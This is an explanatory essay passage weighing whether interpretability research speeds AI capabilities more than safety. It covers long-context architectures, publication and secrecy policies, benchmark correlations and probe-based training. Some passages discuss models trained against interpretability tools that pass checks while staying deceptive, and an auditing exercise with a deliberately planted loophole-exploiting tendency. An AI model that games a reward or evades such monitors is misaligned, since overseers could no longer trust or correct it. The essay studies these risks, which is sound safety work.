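Finally, models need long texts to learn from. DeepSeek emphasized collecting long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. It began training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and then extended them to 16,000, 64,000 and a million, so that most of the training could use lengths at which attention takes little compute. Wu and colleagues found that training on longer sequences reuses existing retrieval heads, which helps explain why such late extension works. Developers were already extending models this way before that study.

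The table puts the main models in order.

| Model | Year | How its layers use earlier text | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | Full attention | 2,048 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | Full attention | 128,000 |
| MiniMax M2 | 2025 | Full attention | 192,000 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | KDA, with attention in one layer of four | 1 million |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | Mostly Mamba-2, with a few attention layers | 1 million |
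| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Compressed and sparse attention | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | KDA, with attention in about one layer of four | 1 million |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | Sparse attention | 128,000 (256,000 with YaRN) |

Context length doubled six times from Pythia to Llama 3.1, with full attention in every layer. Recurrent layers helped Moonshot and NVIDIA with the three further doublings needed to reach a million tokens, but DeepSeek reached that length without them. So even if interpretability had been essential to Mamba and KDA, developers would still have had another way to reach a million tokens.

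### Advertised and usable context

A model that accepts a million tokens may still miss much of the text. A.X K2's developers tested whether it could find a hidden sentence in 512,000 tokens, but they don't advertise that length. They note that finding a sentence doesn't show that a model understands a long text.

DeepSeek tested several models at a million tokens on two harder benchmarks, MRCR and CorpusQA. MRCR measures retrieval from the context, and CorpusQA measures question answering over a large collection of text. DeepSeek considers CorpusQA closer to real use.

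| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

All of these models accept the full text, but even the best one answered more than a quarter of the CorpusQA questions incorrectly. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that, so this model is most reliable on inputs up to about an eighth of the advertised length. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and an independent evaluation might rank the models differently.

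Letting DeepSeek-V4-Pro reason before answering nearly doubled its score on both benchmarks, with no change to its layers. This gain is larger than the gap between any two models in the table at full reasoning effort. How well a model uses a long text therefore depends heavily on training that has little to do with its attention design.

A closed model has the top score, and the companies that make the leading closed models don't publish enough about their architectures to show whether the models use recurrent layers, sparse attention or learned sinks. OpenAI has published the design of its gpt-oss models, which includes sinks and short attention windows, but it may build its closed models differently.

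## Whether interpretability helps capabilities more than safety

Interpretability research gave the designers of H3 a test, a reason to work on recall and perhaps part of a layer's design. This was a modest side effect on capabilities. Whether it was worth it depends on how much the same research helps safety, and on whether the balance will shift as researchers understand models better.

No one has measured the two effects on a common scale, so much of the evidence is the judgement of people in the field. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) collected several such judgements in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that April, the month after the Hyena announcement. They wanted to know whether findings about the inner workings of models could speed up capabilities more than alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The answers disagree with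 one another, and most are a few paragraphs long and contain no data. But they rest on factual claims, and later events provide evidence about several of these.

### The case for concern

The worry starts from the observation that people can improve a system more easily if they understand it. Hobbhahn and Chan draw a comparison with biology, where a better understanding of the body led to better medicine. They suggest that making a language model easier to understand might also make it work better, or that a finding might give designers a reason to try something new. Interpretability tools might also shorten the cycle of changing a model and checking the result, for example by showing whether it has learned a particular concept. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no network that had become more capable because someone made it more interpretable, but they knew of two capability papers whose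 authors had confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation.

Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and capabilities goals are easier to reach. A new layer succeeds if it lowers perplexity or runs faster, which a team can measure with a training run. A method for detecting deception has to work on models that may hide what they are doing, and researchers have few realistic examples to test it on. Hobbhahn and Chan add that most people in machine learning either want to make systems more capable or have career reasons to do so. Most people who use a public finding will therefore use it to build better models.

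Publishing interpretability research can help more people working on capabilities than on safety without speeding up capabilities more. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and a finding saves a month of work for one in ten people in each group. About 99% of those who benefit work on capabilities, but both fields save the same proportion of their labour, so neither advances relative to the other. Publishing would favour capabilities only if a typical finding were more useful for building models than for making them safe. Even an equal speed-up, though, leaves governments and everyone else less time to prepare for stronger systems.

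James Payor, a commenter on the post, believes that much of the field helps capabilities more than safety. Payor thinks that whole classes of mechanistic interpretability aim to understand architectures in ways that would make them easier to improve. Researchers come to understand their networks a little better, and then someone uses this understanding to design or scale up a more complicated network that nobody understands. Payor concedes that the examples aren't great and that not much had happened yet in either direction. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* praises the research but argues that it involves a real trade-off.

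The most far-reaching claim in Hobbhahn and Chan's collection comes from a researcher identified only as Lucius, who thinks that proper alignment requires vastly more understanding than anyone has. As a rough standard, Lucius suggests that researchers should be able to write a language model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, in the programming language C, without numerical optimisation. Lucius expects this level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people found today's architectures mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork" and there is little reason to think that those architectures come close to what the hardware and data allow.

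Nobody has reached that level of understanding, so the claim remains untested. Lucius was right that 2023 architectures could be improved a lot, at least in their use of memory. But developers such as DeepSeek have since greatly reduced memory use without knowing in detail how a model computes its answers.

Another commenter doubts that researchers can separate the two kinds of benefit at all. The same quantum mechanics underlies both reactors and bombs, and the commenter expects the theory of neural networks to be similar. Some insights may favour safety a little more than others, but people would often find out which ones only years after publication.

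### Why many researchers were less worried

Hobbhahn and Chan themselves point out that most advances in capabilities came from trial and error combined with high-level insights, not from a detailed understanding of networks. The history of long-context models fits this description, from Primer's automated search to Moonshot's trials of different layer ratios. But general insights can be useful too, and the H3 team took mainly a general idea from Olsson and colleagues. So engineers can manage without circuit-level explanations, but it is unclear how much they owe to interpretability researchers' broader ideas.

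Others thought publication would help safety. One commenter argued that because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, publishing is very good for relative progress. The strength of this argument depends on the finding. In the earlier example, suppose the finding saves a month for one in ten safety researchers but only one in a thousand capabilities researchers. Ten people benefit in each field, but safety gains a hundred times as much relative to its size. A better method for locating circuits might have this effect. The discovery of induction heads probably did not, because it was also useful to architecture designers.

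Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wants the field to be large and thriving, which means including academics who are excited about capabilities. Nanda worries about direct effects on capabilities, such as those from induction heads, but considers indirect effects too hard to predict to be worth agonising over. Nanda suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. A contributor named Richard goes further, thinking that publishing almost all of this work is straightforwardly good and that its risks rank far below other problems in AI safety.

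A larger interpretability field might also draw people away from capabilities research. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne described colleagues who publish many papers that safety researchers might call capabilities work. The commenter thought some of them would switch to interpretability if it looked interesting or prestigious, though they would be drawn to dual-use topics. The commenter would still count that as progress, since these academics will publish something anyway.

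Stephen Casper, another contributor, observes that many techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them worse at their task. Casper's examples include forcing a network to keep its concepts separate, dividing it into modules and compressing it. Hobbhahn and Chan mention an approach called SoLU that made networks somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss of performance, but they know of no interpretability approach that improved performance.

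This is a good reply to the fear that interpretable networks will be more powerful. It hardly applies to induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues found them in ordinary transformers. A designer can use such a finding without making a new model more interpretable. Casper also doubts that mechanistic interpretability is the most important case to worry about. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, is also relevant to alignment, and Casper wrote that it was already changing the world.

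### If interpretability is too weak to matter

Nanda and Lucius agree that interpretability had done little for capabilities by 2023 because researchers weren't yet good at it. Much remained to be done two years later. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A feature is a combination of neurons that corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the researchers had found perhaps 3% of Sonnet's at best.

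If interpretability is too weak to help capabilities, however, it may also be too weak to help safety. Nanda accepts this and thinks that it has had little impact on either. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the two effects grow in proportion, because better tools give better insights for both purposes. If u stands for how well researchers understand models, and a and c for how much each unit of understanding helps safety and capabilities, then

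net effect = a·u − c·u = (a − c)·u

If u is small, the net effect is small, but whether it is positive depends only on whether a is larger than c. The weakness of current methods is therefore a reason to think that little is at stake so far, but not that the research is good on balance. If c is larger than a, progress in interpretability will make matters worse.

The benefits to capabilities and safety may not grow in proportion. A capabilities researcher can use a finding that is only partly right, because experiments will expose the mistakes. Olsson and colleagues' main claim about large models has not held up well, yet it led the H3 team to a useful test, and the team could use perplexity to check whether the new layer worked. Someone who wants to rule out hidden goals in a model needs a method that misses very little, and has no comparable score to check it with. Partial understanding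 may therefore help capabilities earlier than it helps this kind of safety work. If so, interpretability's poor safety record to date would be weak evidence about what better methods could achieve, and the balance would be least favourable to safety in the years before those methods arrive.

Some safety work tolerates errors much better. Finding one dangerous tendency in an audit is useful even if the method misses ten others, so one would expect interpretability to help safety first in audits.

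### What a survey and a citation study found

Interpretability may also influence engineers in ways that would not appear in architecture papers. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that Chris Olah, a founder of the field, must have helped people become better engineers, since machine learning courses use his explanations so widely. Another replied that courses choose them because they are interesting and well presented. The first commenter expected that Olah's work would do well among leading practitioners' reading recommendations, but declined to bet at even odds that it would reach the top ten.

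Nobody seems to have run that survey, but Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question in *From Insights to Actions*. Between March and June 2024, they surveyed 138 people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. They also analysed the citations among 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at the field's two main conferences from 2018 to 2023.

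Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability and analysis research. Among those who don't work on it, 60% get research ideas from it, and 65% have changed how they think about what models can and can't do. The diffuse influence that the commenters were arguing about appears to be common.

Interpretability seems to have less influence on how new models are built. Of the five areas in the survey, respondents rated interpretability least important for engineering large language models, with 31% calling it unimportant and 47% somewhat important, while 72% called it very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning. When asked why the research matters, 90% said it helps people understand what models can and cannot do, 59% said it makes models more trustworthy, and 50% counted improved capabilities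 as a benefit.

The citation analysis had similar results. Most citations of interpretability research come from papers in other areas, and papers on efficient methods are among those that cite it most often. Mosbach and colleagues also read several hundred papers more closely. They found that interpretability findings had strongly influenced many new methods, but that the most influential papers from outside the field cited such findings without being driven by them. Mamba and *Kimi Linear* fit that pattern fairly well, since interpretability influenced their tests more than the design of their layers.

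These results don't settle whether interpretability helps capabilities more than safety. Mosbach and colleagues asked about progress in general and counted any research aimed at a deeper understanding of language systems, most of which has no connection with AI safety. People who value the subject may also have been more likely to answer. Respondents who work on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know its limits better, or the others may have read only its best papers.

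### Olah's case for progress through understanding

Olah, who later cofounded Anthropic, had considered the problem well before H3. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is another researcher's account of conversations with Olah, who was then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. The researcher warns that it is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. According to this account, Olah agreed that interpretability probably speeds up capabilities and that this is partly bad, but he was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh the harm.

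The argument depends on whether designers who understand their models can outdo automated methods, such as programs that search for good architectures. If they can, capabilities will advance faster, but the field will also move towards deliberate design, in which people build systems knowing why they work and how they might fail. Olah expected this to help alignment considerably. If automated methods work better, designers will have no use for interpretability, so it won't speed up capabilities, and safety researchers can still use it to audit finished models. In Olah's view, interpretability therefore speeds up capabilities only in the first case, where the benefit to alignment outweighs the harm.

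Olah also expected deliberate design to change what people consider acceptable. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see no reason to worry about building a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse the forces in a bridge, they would notice when nobody had done so. Similarly, if developers usually understood part of how their models work, the parts they didn't understand would look more alarming.

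H3 and Hyena are a poor fit for this argument because they show that interpretability research can cause harm without a safety benefit. Their designers could use recall tests to select a layer without knowing how it passed them. Interpretability helped them build something new without helping them understand it better.

Hobbhahn and Chan think a world with more efficient and interpretable models might be better than one in which capabilities come from scale and trial and error. But they expect other people to quickly modify any interpretable architecture in ways that make it harder to understand again. A commenter similarly doubted that understandable components would be enough, since a developer could assemble them into a system that nobody understands. Olah's bet could still succeed if interpretability became good enough for designers to rely on throughout development.

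### Using interpretability to train a model

The company Goodfire is working towards what it calls intentional design, which means predicting what a model would learn from each piece of training data and intervening where necessary so that it learns something else. Goodfire describes this as a long-term goal, and its early demonstration is much simpler.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to train it to make fewer false claims. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so it works best when a program can check the answer cheaply, as in mathematics. Checking the facts in a long answer is expensive because it takes a strong model with web search, so the Goodfire team wanted a cheaper source of rewards.

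They used probes, which are small networks that predict some property of a text from the vectors inside a model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first labelled the claims in a large number of Gemma's answers as supported or false, and the team trained the probes to reproduce such labels. The system then works as follows:

- One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
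- When a claim looks false, the system asks the model to keep it, retract it or correct it.
- Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the response has solved the problem. Their estimate becomes the main part of the reward.

This cost about one ninetieth as much per rewarded response as asking Gemini.

The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original when the probes were running and the system chose the best of 32 possible responses to each suspect claim. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors on its own, 35 because corrections stayed in the text and the model then made fewer errors later, and 13 because the model retracted or corrected them. Results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

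Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The original model already hallucinated roughly 31% less with the same monitoring and its corrections inserted in the text. Training considerably improved the whole system but changed the model's unaided behaviour by only 10 points.

Even so, this is a more direct contribution than anything in the H3 case, because Prasad and colleagues used an interpretability method in training itself, not just as a source of ideas or tests. The result is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities, since a model that makes fewer false claims is both safer to rely on and a better product. It also provides little evidence about Lucius's prediction, because the probes were trained on labelled examples and nobody had to work out how Gemma represents or computes whether a claim is true.

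Hobbhahn and Chan warned that developers might train models against the interpretability tools meant to detect deception, producing models that pass the tests but are still deceptive in ways nobody has thought of. Olah and several coauthors had earlier made a similar point, that a model might learn to look right in the interface without being right.

Prasad and colleagues took a precaution against this. During training, the reward probes read the vectors of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response, so the model in training cannot earn rewards by changing how it represents facts internally. It could still learn wordings that cause the probes to give wrong estimates. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the probes remained useful as monitors after training. That is encouraging for hallucinations in a model of this size, but a stronger model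 that conceals information would be a much harder test.

### Using interpretability to audit a model

In 2019, Olah ranked auditing first among the ways interpretability might help safety. Olah's team was developing an "auditing game" to measure progress. One researcher secretly changes a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the images the network gets wrong.

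Amodei describes a version of this exercise with a language model. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively.

This is limited evidence that the tools can help with a realistic safety task. Amodei's account doesn't compare teams that had the tools with teams that lacked them, so it can't show how much the tools contributed. The teams also knew there was a problem to find. An auditor examining a new model before release doesn't know whether there is one, and has to decide when to stop a search that has found nothing. Amodei calls the exercise practical experience and says the methods still need to scale. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably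 by 2027.

Audits can also improve capabilities. Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, and also its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. A developer who knows the weaknesses can train the model to overcome them. Goodfire gives an example in which safety and product quality are almost the same thing. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". Better debugging tools might have let the company trace that impression to a specific cause before release.

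Interpretability could also lead to wider use of AI without making any model more capable. Amodei notes that some laws require lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which rules out models that nobody can explain. Anthropic plans to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers value explanations. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post had already argued over whether such interests shape the company's research. One suspected that its interpretability team feels substantial pressure to produce work that excites colleagues, which often relates to capabilities. Another expected the team to choose its own directions almost freely. Amodei's plan shows that the company sees commercial value in interpretability, but not that this value determines what the team studies.

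### Targeted and exploratory research

Some safety researchers responded to H3 by proposing narrower aims for interpretability. Exploratory research tries to understand architectures and training in general, as Anthropic's early work on transformers did. Targeted research examines something that matters directly for alignment, such as a model's values or signs that it is deceiving someone. These researchers argued that exploration finds whatever is easiest to find and use, and that most of this will help capabilities because they are easier to improve than alignment. Supporters cited activation steering as a product of more targeted work. In this technique, researchers add a vector to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour.

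Defenders of exploratory research reply that a targeted project can only address problems people have already thought of, while a broad understanding of models might reveal dangers nobody knew to look for. They also consider it unfair to judge exploratory research by how many alignment methods it has produced so far, because it aims for a much more complete understanding first.

The long-context cases somewhat support the argument for targeting. Induction heads came from exploratory research, and so did the most useful ideas that architecture designers took from interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly thought in 2023 that fundamental insights carried the most risk, because they could change architectures or training, and that detection methods such as probes carried less.

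Goodfire's experiment complicates this, because Prasad and colleagues used probes as a training signal within three years of that assessment. Their project was also targeted at one specific behaviour, and it improved the product because customers want accurate answers. Research on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, could likewise help someone who wanted to increase it.

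Research on a narrow topic can thus still lead to capability gains, and whether developers want more of the property under study matters at least as much as how narrow the topic is. Few customers would pay for a model with hidden goals, so a method that only detects such goals does little to help anyone build a more capable model. But a company that trusted the method might release a powerful model sooner.

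## Choosing and publishing safety research that could raise capabilities

Anthropic published its work on induction heads, so anyone designing a new architecture could read it. The company could instead have shown the results to a few trusted researchers, kept them to itself, or studied something else. Safety researchers have proposed rules for choosing among these options, and a few organisations have tried limiting who sees their results.

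### Open publication

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether to publish interpretability research at all, beginning with the reasons in favour. Alignment is probably too hard for one group, and researchers can only combine their work if they can read each other's. Newcomers and researchers without connections depend on public papers to learn and to get noticed. Researchers who expect outside readers also take more care over their results. Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability suits academic venues particularly well because it is less speculative than other safety work.

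Publishing the induction-heads paper was useful because researchers outside Anthropic later weakened Olsson and colleagues' main claim about large models. If the paper had stayed private, Anthropic might have kept relying on a claim that was too strong.

Secrecy also slows the development of tools. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues that interpretability software, like cars or PyTorch (a library for building neural networks), becomes good through thousands of small corrections by its users. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models, and did so to improve them. This is a good argument for releasing software, but it applies less well to a finding such as induction heads, which a designer can use after reading one paper.

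The main drawback of open publication is that nobody can reverse it. Even if researchers delete a paper, other people will have copies, and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it.

### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend matching the audience to the risk. They describe four levels of publication, each with a larger readership than the one before:

1. Researchers send a private document to a few people who are likely to benefit from it and will keep it confidential.
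2. They post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which are public but have an unusually high share of readers who care about alignment.
3. They release a preprint, the minimum for academic recognition.
4. They submit it to a major conference, where most readers will care more about capabilities.

A popular thread on social media can bring work from any level to a large audience, as happened with Nanda's research on grokking.

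To choose a level, researchers compare how easily the work could advance alignment with how easily it could advance capabilities. They share work with high capability potential only with the private circle at first, but can share work with little such potential at any level. Hobbhahn and Chan worry most about foundational insights and see very little risk in further evidence for a known finding, such as one more circuit. They advise researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior, and tell beginners without a mentor not to worry much.

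The proposal relies on Hobbhahn and Chan's view that most of a project's direct value for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. If they are right, a private release loses little of that value. It mostly leaves out newcomers, who have the most to gain from public papers.

Under this rule, the 2022 paper would have counted as foundational and started in the private circle. The H3 team would probably not have seen it, and would have lacked a strong reason to test recall. But Elhage and colleagues had already described the circuit in a public 2021 paper, so Anthropic would have had to restrict that paper too to keep the circuit private. The rule also doesn't specify when a paper should move to the next level. If Anthropic had released the 2022 paper after six months, H3 would probably have been delayed by six months at most.

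### Research closure

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, argues for a stricter policy he calls "closure" in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Researchers from different organisations would share findings freely, but only within a network whose members commit not to use them to advance capabilities.

Soares doesn't want all interpretability research to go private immediately. Soares guesses that the field was not yet near insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that going private would hinder the growth it needed. But if the field succeeds enough to make a difference, Soares expects researchers to find serious capability improvements before they learn how to make AI safe. They would need to start working privately before they find those improvements. Soares puts a higher priority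 on keeping direct capabilities research private, because that work advances the frontier far more than interpretability does.

Setting up such a network is difficult. One commenter suggests non-disclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and standard ways of communicating at different levels of security. The contributor Lucius wanted researchers to establish norms of secrecy early, so they would not have to invent them when time was short. James Payor favours keeping work within a local cluster but, when asked how to do this across organisations, had no better answer than keeping it inside a single research group, which is little help to independent researchers.

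Keeping research closed may also change who leads the field. Another commenter on Soares's essay points out that the researchers who hold back their work will be those who worry most about alignment. The fastest progress would then come from teams that share freely and believe more capable systems will turn out aligned anyway.

Anthropic, which made the induction-heads finding, builds commercial models. A network like the one Soares describes would have had to exclude Anthropic or trust it to keep its interpretability researchers' insights from its model designers. Without such a barrier, secrecy would have stopped the H3 team from using the finding but left Anthropic, a frontier developer, free to use it.

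### What MIRI and Conjecture tried

MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) describes most of the organisation's research as "nondisclosed-by-default". Under this policy, results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about optimisation and alignment, and it described two ways such work could turn out. The work might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Users can then see how large the rounding error could be, but their computers do not get any faster, so publishing the method is safe. Or the work might resemble probability theory, which cannot classify a picture of a cat by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. MIRI found it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight it would have, and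 concluded that it should delay releases, possibly for a very long time. The discovery of induction heads is closer to the second kind, because it gave architecture designers a new way to think about their problem without solving it.

MIRI also thought these indirect effects matter less if advanced AI is very near, because an insight would have less time to influence capabilities research. The induction-heads case suggests that such influence can come quickly, since H3 appeared nine months after the paper that motivated it.

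MIRI also meant secrecy to speed up its own work. Its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not thought through. They felt able to think more freely in closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest a drawback of open research. If every idea has to be safe to publish, people may avoid a whole area where the best ideas lie.

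But MIRI also expected the policy to make it harder to hire and evaluate researchers, get feedback, help others, and convince donors. It considered these drawbacks substantial and said they were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had enough money and cared less about outreach. A new group that needs grants and recruits would find the same policy much harder to adopt.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project that had seemed most exciting had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem, or a flaw in the theory. Soares didn't blame secrecy or reconsider the policy in the update, and MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default. In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its main focus.

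One failed project is not enough to conclude that secrecy doesn't work, especially since MIRI was attempting something very ambitious. But because MIRI kept the technical work private, outsiders cannot tell which of the three explanations is right, and another group could spend years on the same idea without knowing why it failed. Secrecy also means that donors cannot tell a team with valuable secrets from one with nothing to publish.

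Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, chose a more selective system. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers infohazards (information that could cause harm if it spread) that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The company assumes that alignment research will sometimes produce them. It marks every internal project as secret, private or public. Employees may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups.

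Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, each restricted project has an access document that lists who knows about it and what they may disclose, and a coordinator has access to all of these projects. The policy acknowledges that the lists are themselves a minor security risk. It also says that ideas are very hard to track, so the company tries to contain them within projects or code repositories.

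This difficulty would have been serious for induction heads. The H3 team mainly borrowed an idea that fits into one sentence, that models learn from context largely by looking up what followed earlier occurrences of a token. An employee could have passed that on in conversation without sharing any code or data.

### Case-by-case review at Anthropic

Anthropic decides case by case what to publish, whereas MIRI keeps its research secret by default. In a forum reply, Olah wrote that Anthropic doesn't regard any research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe to publish. On a podcast, he said that Anthropic plans to share its safety work rather than hoard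 it.

This kind of review can consider details that a general rule would miss. However, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement, since explaining why it withheld a finding could reveal the finding. A company that sells models also has a commercial reason to keep useful results private, so withholding a result doesn't by itself show that safety was the motive. If Anthropic reviewed the induction-heads paper this way in 2022, it decided to publish.

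### Scoring safety work against general capability

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wants to replace arguments about dual use with measurements. He and Mantas Mazeika proposed that safety research should make systems safer than the normal course of capability progress would. Both later coauthored a larger study with Ren, Basart and colleagues. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

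They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

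The table shows some of the results. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
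| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues conclude that this is true of around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. QuALITY consists of questions about long passages, so a better long-context architecture could raise a model's score on it and look like progress in safety.

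The choice of formula can also hide a capability measure inside a safety measure. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In a simple case where a model always reports confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, it equals

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

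The first term measures calibration, while the second mostly rewards accuracy. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. One that is 80% confident and right 90% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a lower and so better score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

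These results are a good reason to distrust some claims of safety progress, but they cannot show whether one paper made AI more capable. The correlations are calculated across finished models, which differ in many ways. Models trained with more computation tend to do better on almost everything, so a safety score can rise with capability even if no safety research contributed to either. And if ideas from H3 had made every later model somewhat better, both sets of scores would have risen, but the correlation could have stayed the same. Measuring the paper's effect would require comparing models developed with its ideas to models developed without them, and citations and dates could not provide that comparison either.

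Ren and colleagues also leave out transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because it has no well-established benchmarks. Their approach therefore gives the 2022 paper no score.

An experiment on a single model comes closer to measuring cause and effect. In a forum discussion about interpretability, one commenter proposed measuring a model's general capability and its performance on a safety goal, such as detecting hidden backdoors, then checking which of them a new technique improves. The same commenter claimed that transparency research had produced almost no capability gains and asked for an example of a major advance that this research had decisively influenced. Another commenter suggested Hyena, but the evidence falls well short of showing a decisive influence.

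This test works for techniques that change a model. It might have flagged the 2022 paper's smeared keys, which improved one-layer models. But the group's observations and ablations made no model more capable. The H3 team used the paper to decide what to test in its own models, and no measurement of Anthropic's models could have detected that effect.

### An illustrative calculation

No one can measure these effects in advance, so a decision to publish relies on estimates. This example uses invented numbers to show which estimates matter. Suppose researchers have a finding that could save four months of safety work or bring capabilities forward by three months. They can publish it openly or share it with a trusted group.

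| | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the safety benefit | 50% | 30% |
| Expected safety benefit (4 months × chance) | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Chance of the capability gain | 20% | 5% |
| Expected capability gain (3 months × chance) | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Net benefit in months | 1.40 | 1.05 |

If one month of faster capabilities cancels out one month of safety progress, open publication is better. The advantage is small, and any one of the following changes reverses it:

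| Change to the assumptions | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted group has a 40% chance of achieving the safety benefit | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| A month of faster capabilities cancels two months of safety progress | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Open publication has a 35% chance of raising capabilities | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| There is also a 1% chance (0.25% if restricted) of a five-year leap in capabilities | 0.80 | 0.90 |

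The first change concerns a figure that people disagree about, the share of open publication's safety benefit that a trusted group would achieve. The original example puts this share at 60%, and restriction becomes the better choice above about 78%. Hobbhahn and Chan's view that most direct benefits come from a small community supports a high share, while the argument that tools improve through wide use supports a low one. The share is probably higher for a finding that three experts can apply than for a software library that needs thousands of users.

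The last change illustrates Hobbhahn and Chan's point that a few findings have far larger effects than the rest. Five papers that caused no harm are weak evidence about a sixth that might change how everyone builds models. But safety breakthroughs can also be unusually large. If open publication has an added 1% chance of a five-year leap in safety, and restricted release a 0.6% chance, open publication scores higher again, 1.40 to 1.26. The result then depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

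Unlike publication, restricted release can be reversed later, an advantage that the calculation leaves out. MIRI gave this as a reason for its policy, while noting that waiting leaves others less time to build on the work and makes them more likely to duplicate it.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen H3

Olsson and colleagues did not propose an architecture for long texts, and they used smeared keys only as an experiment. A reviewer looking for a design that competitors could copy would not have found one.

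There were more general warning signs, though. The paper was about a capability that already excited researchers. It also proposed an explanation of what attention adds to a language model, while other researchers were trying to replace attention with something that needs less computation. Someone who followed the work on state space models in March 2022 couldn't have predicted H3's two state space models and gates, but could reasonably have guessed that the researchers trying to replace attention would be interested in the paper.

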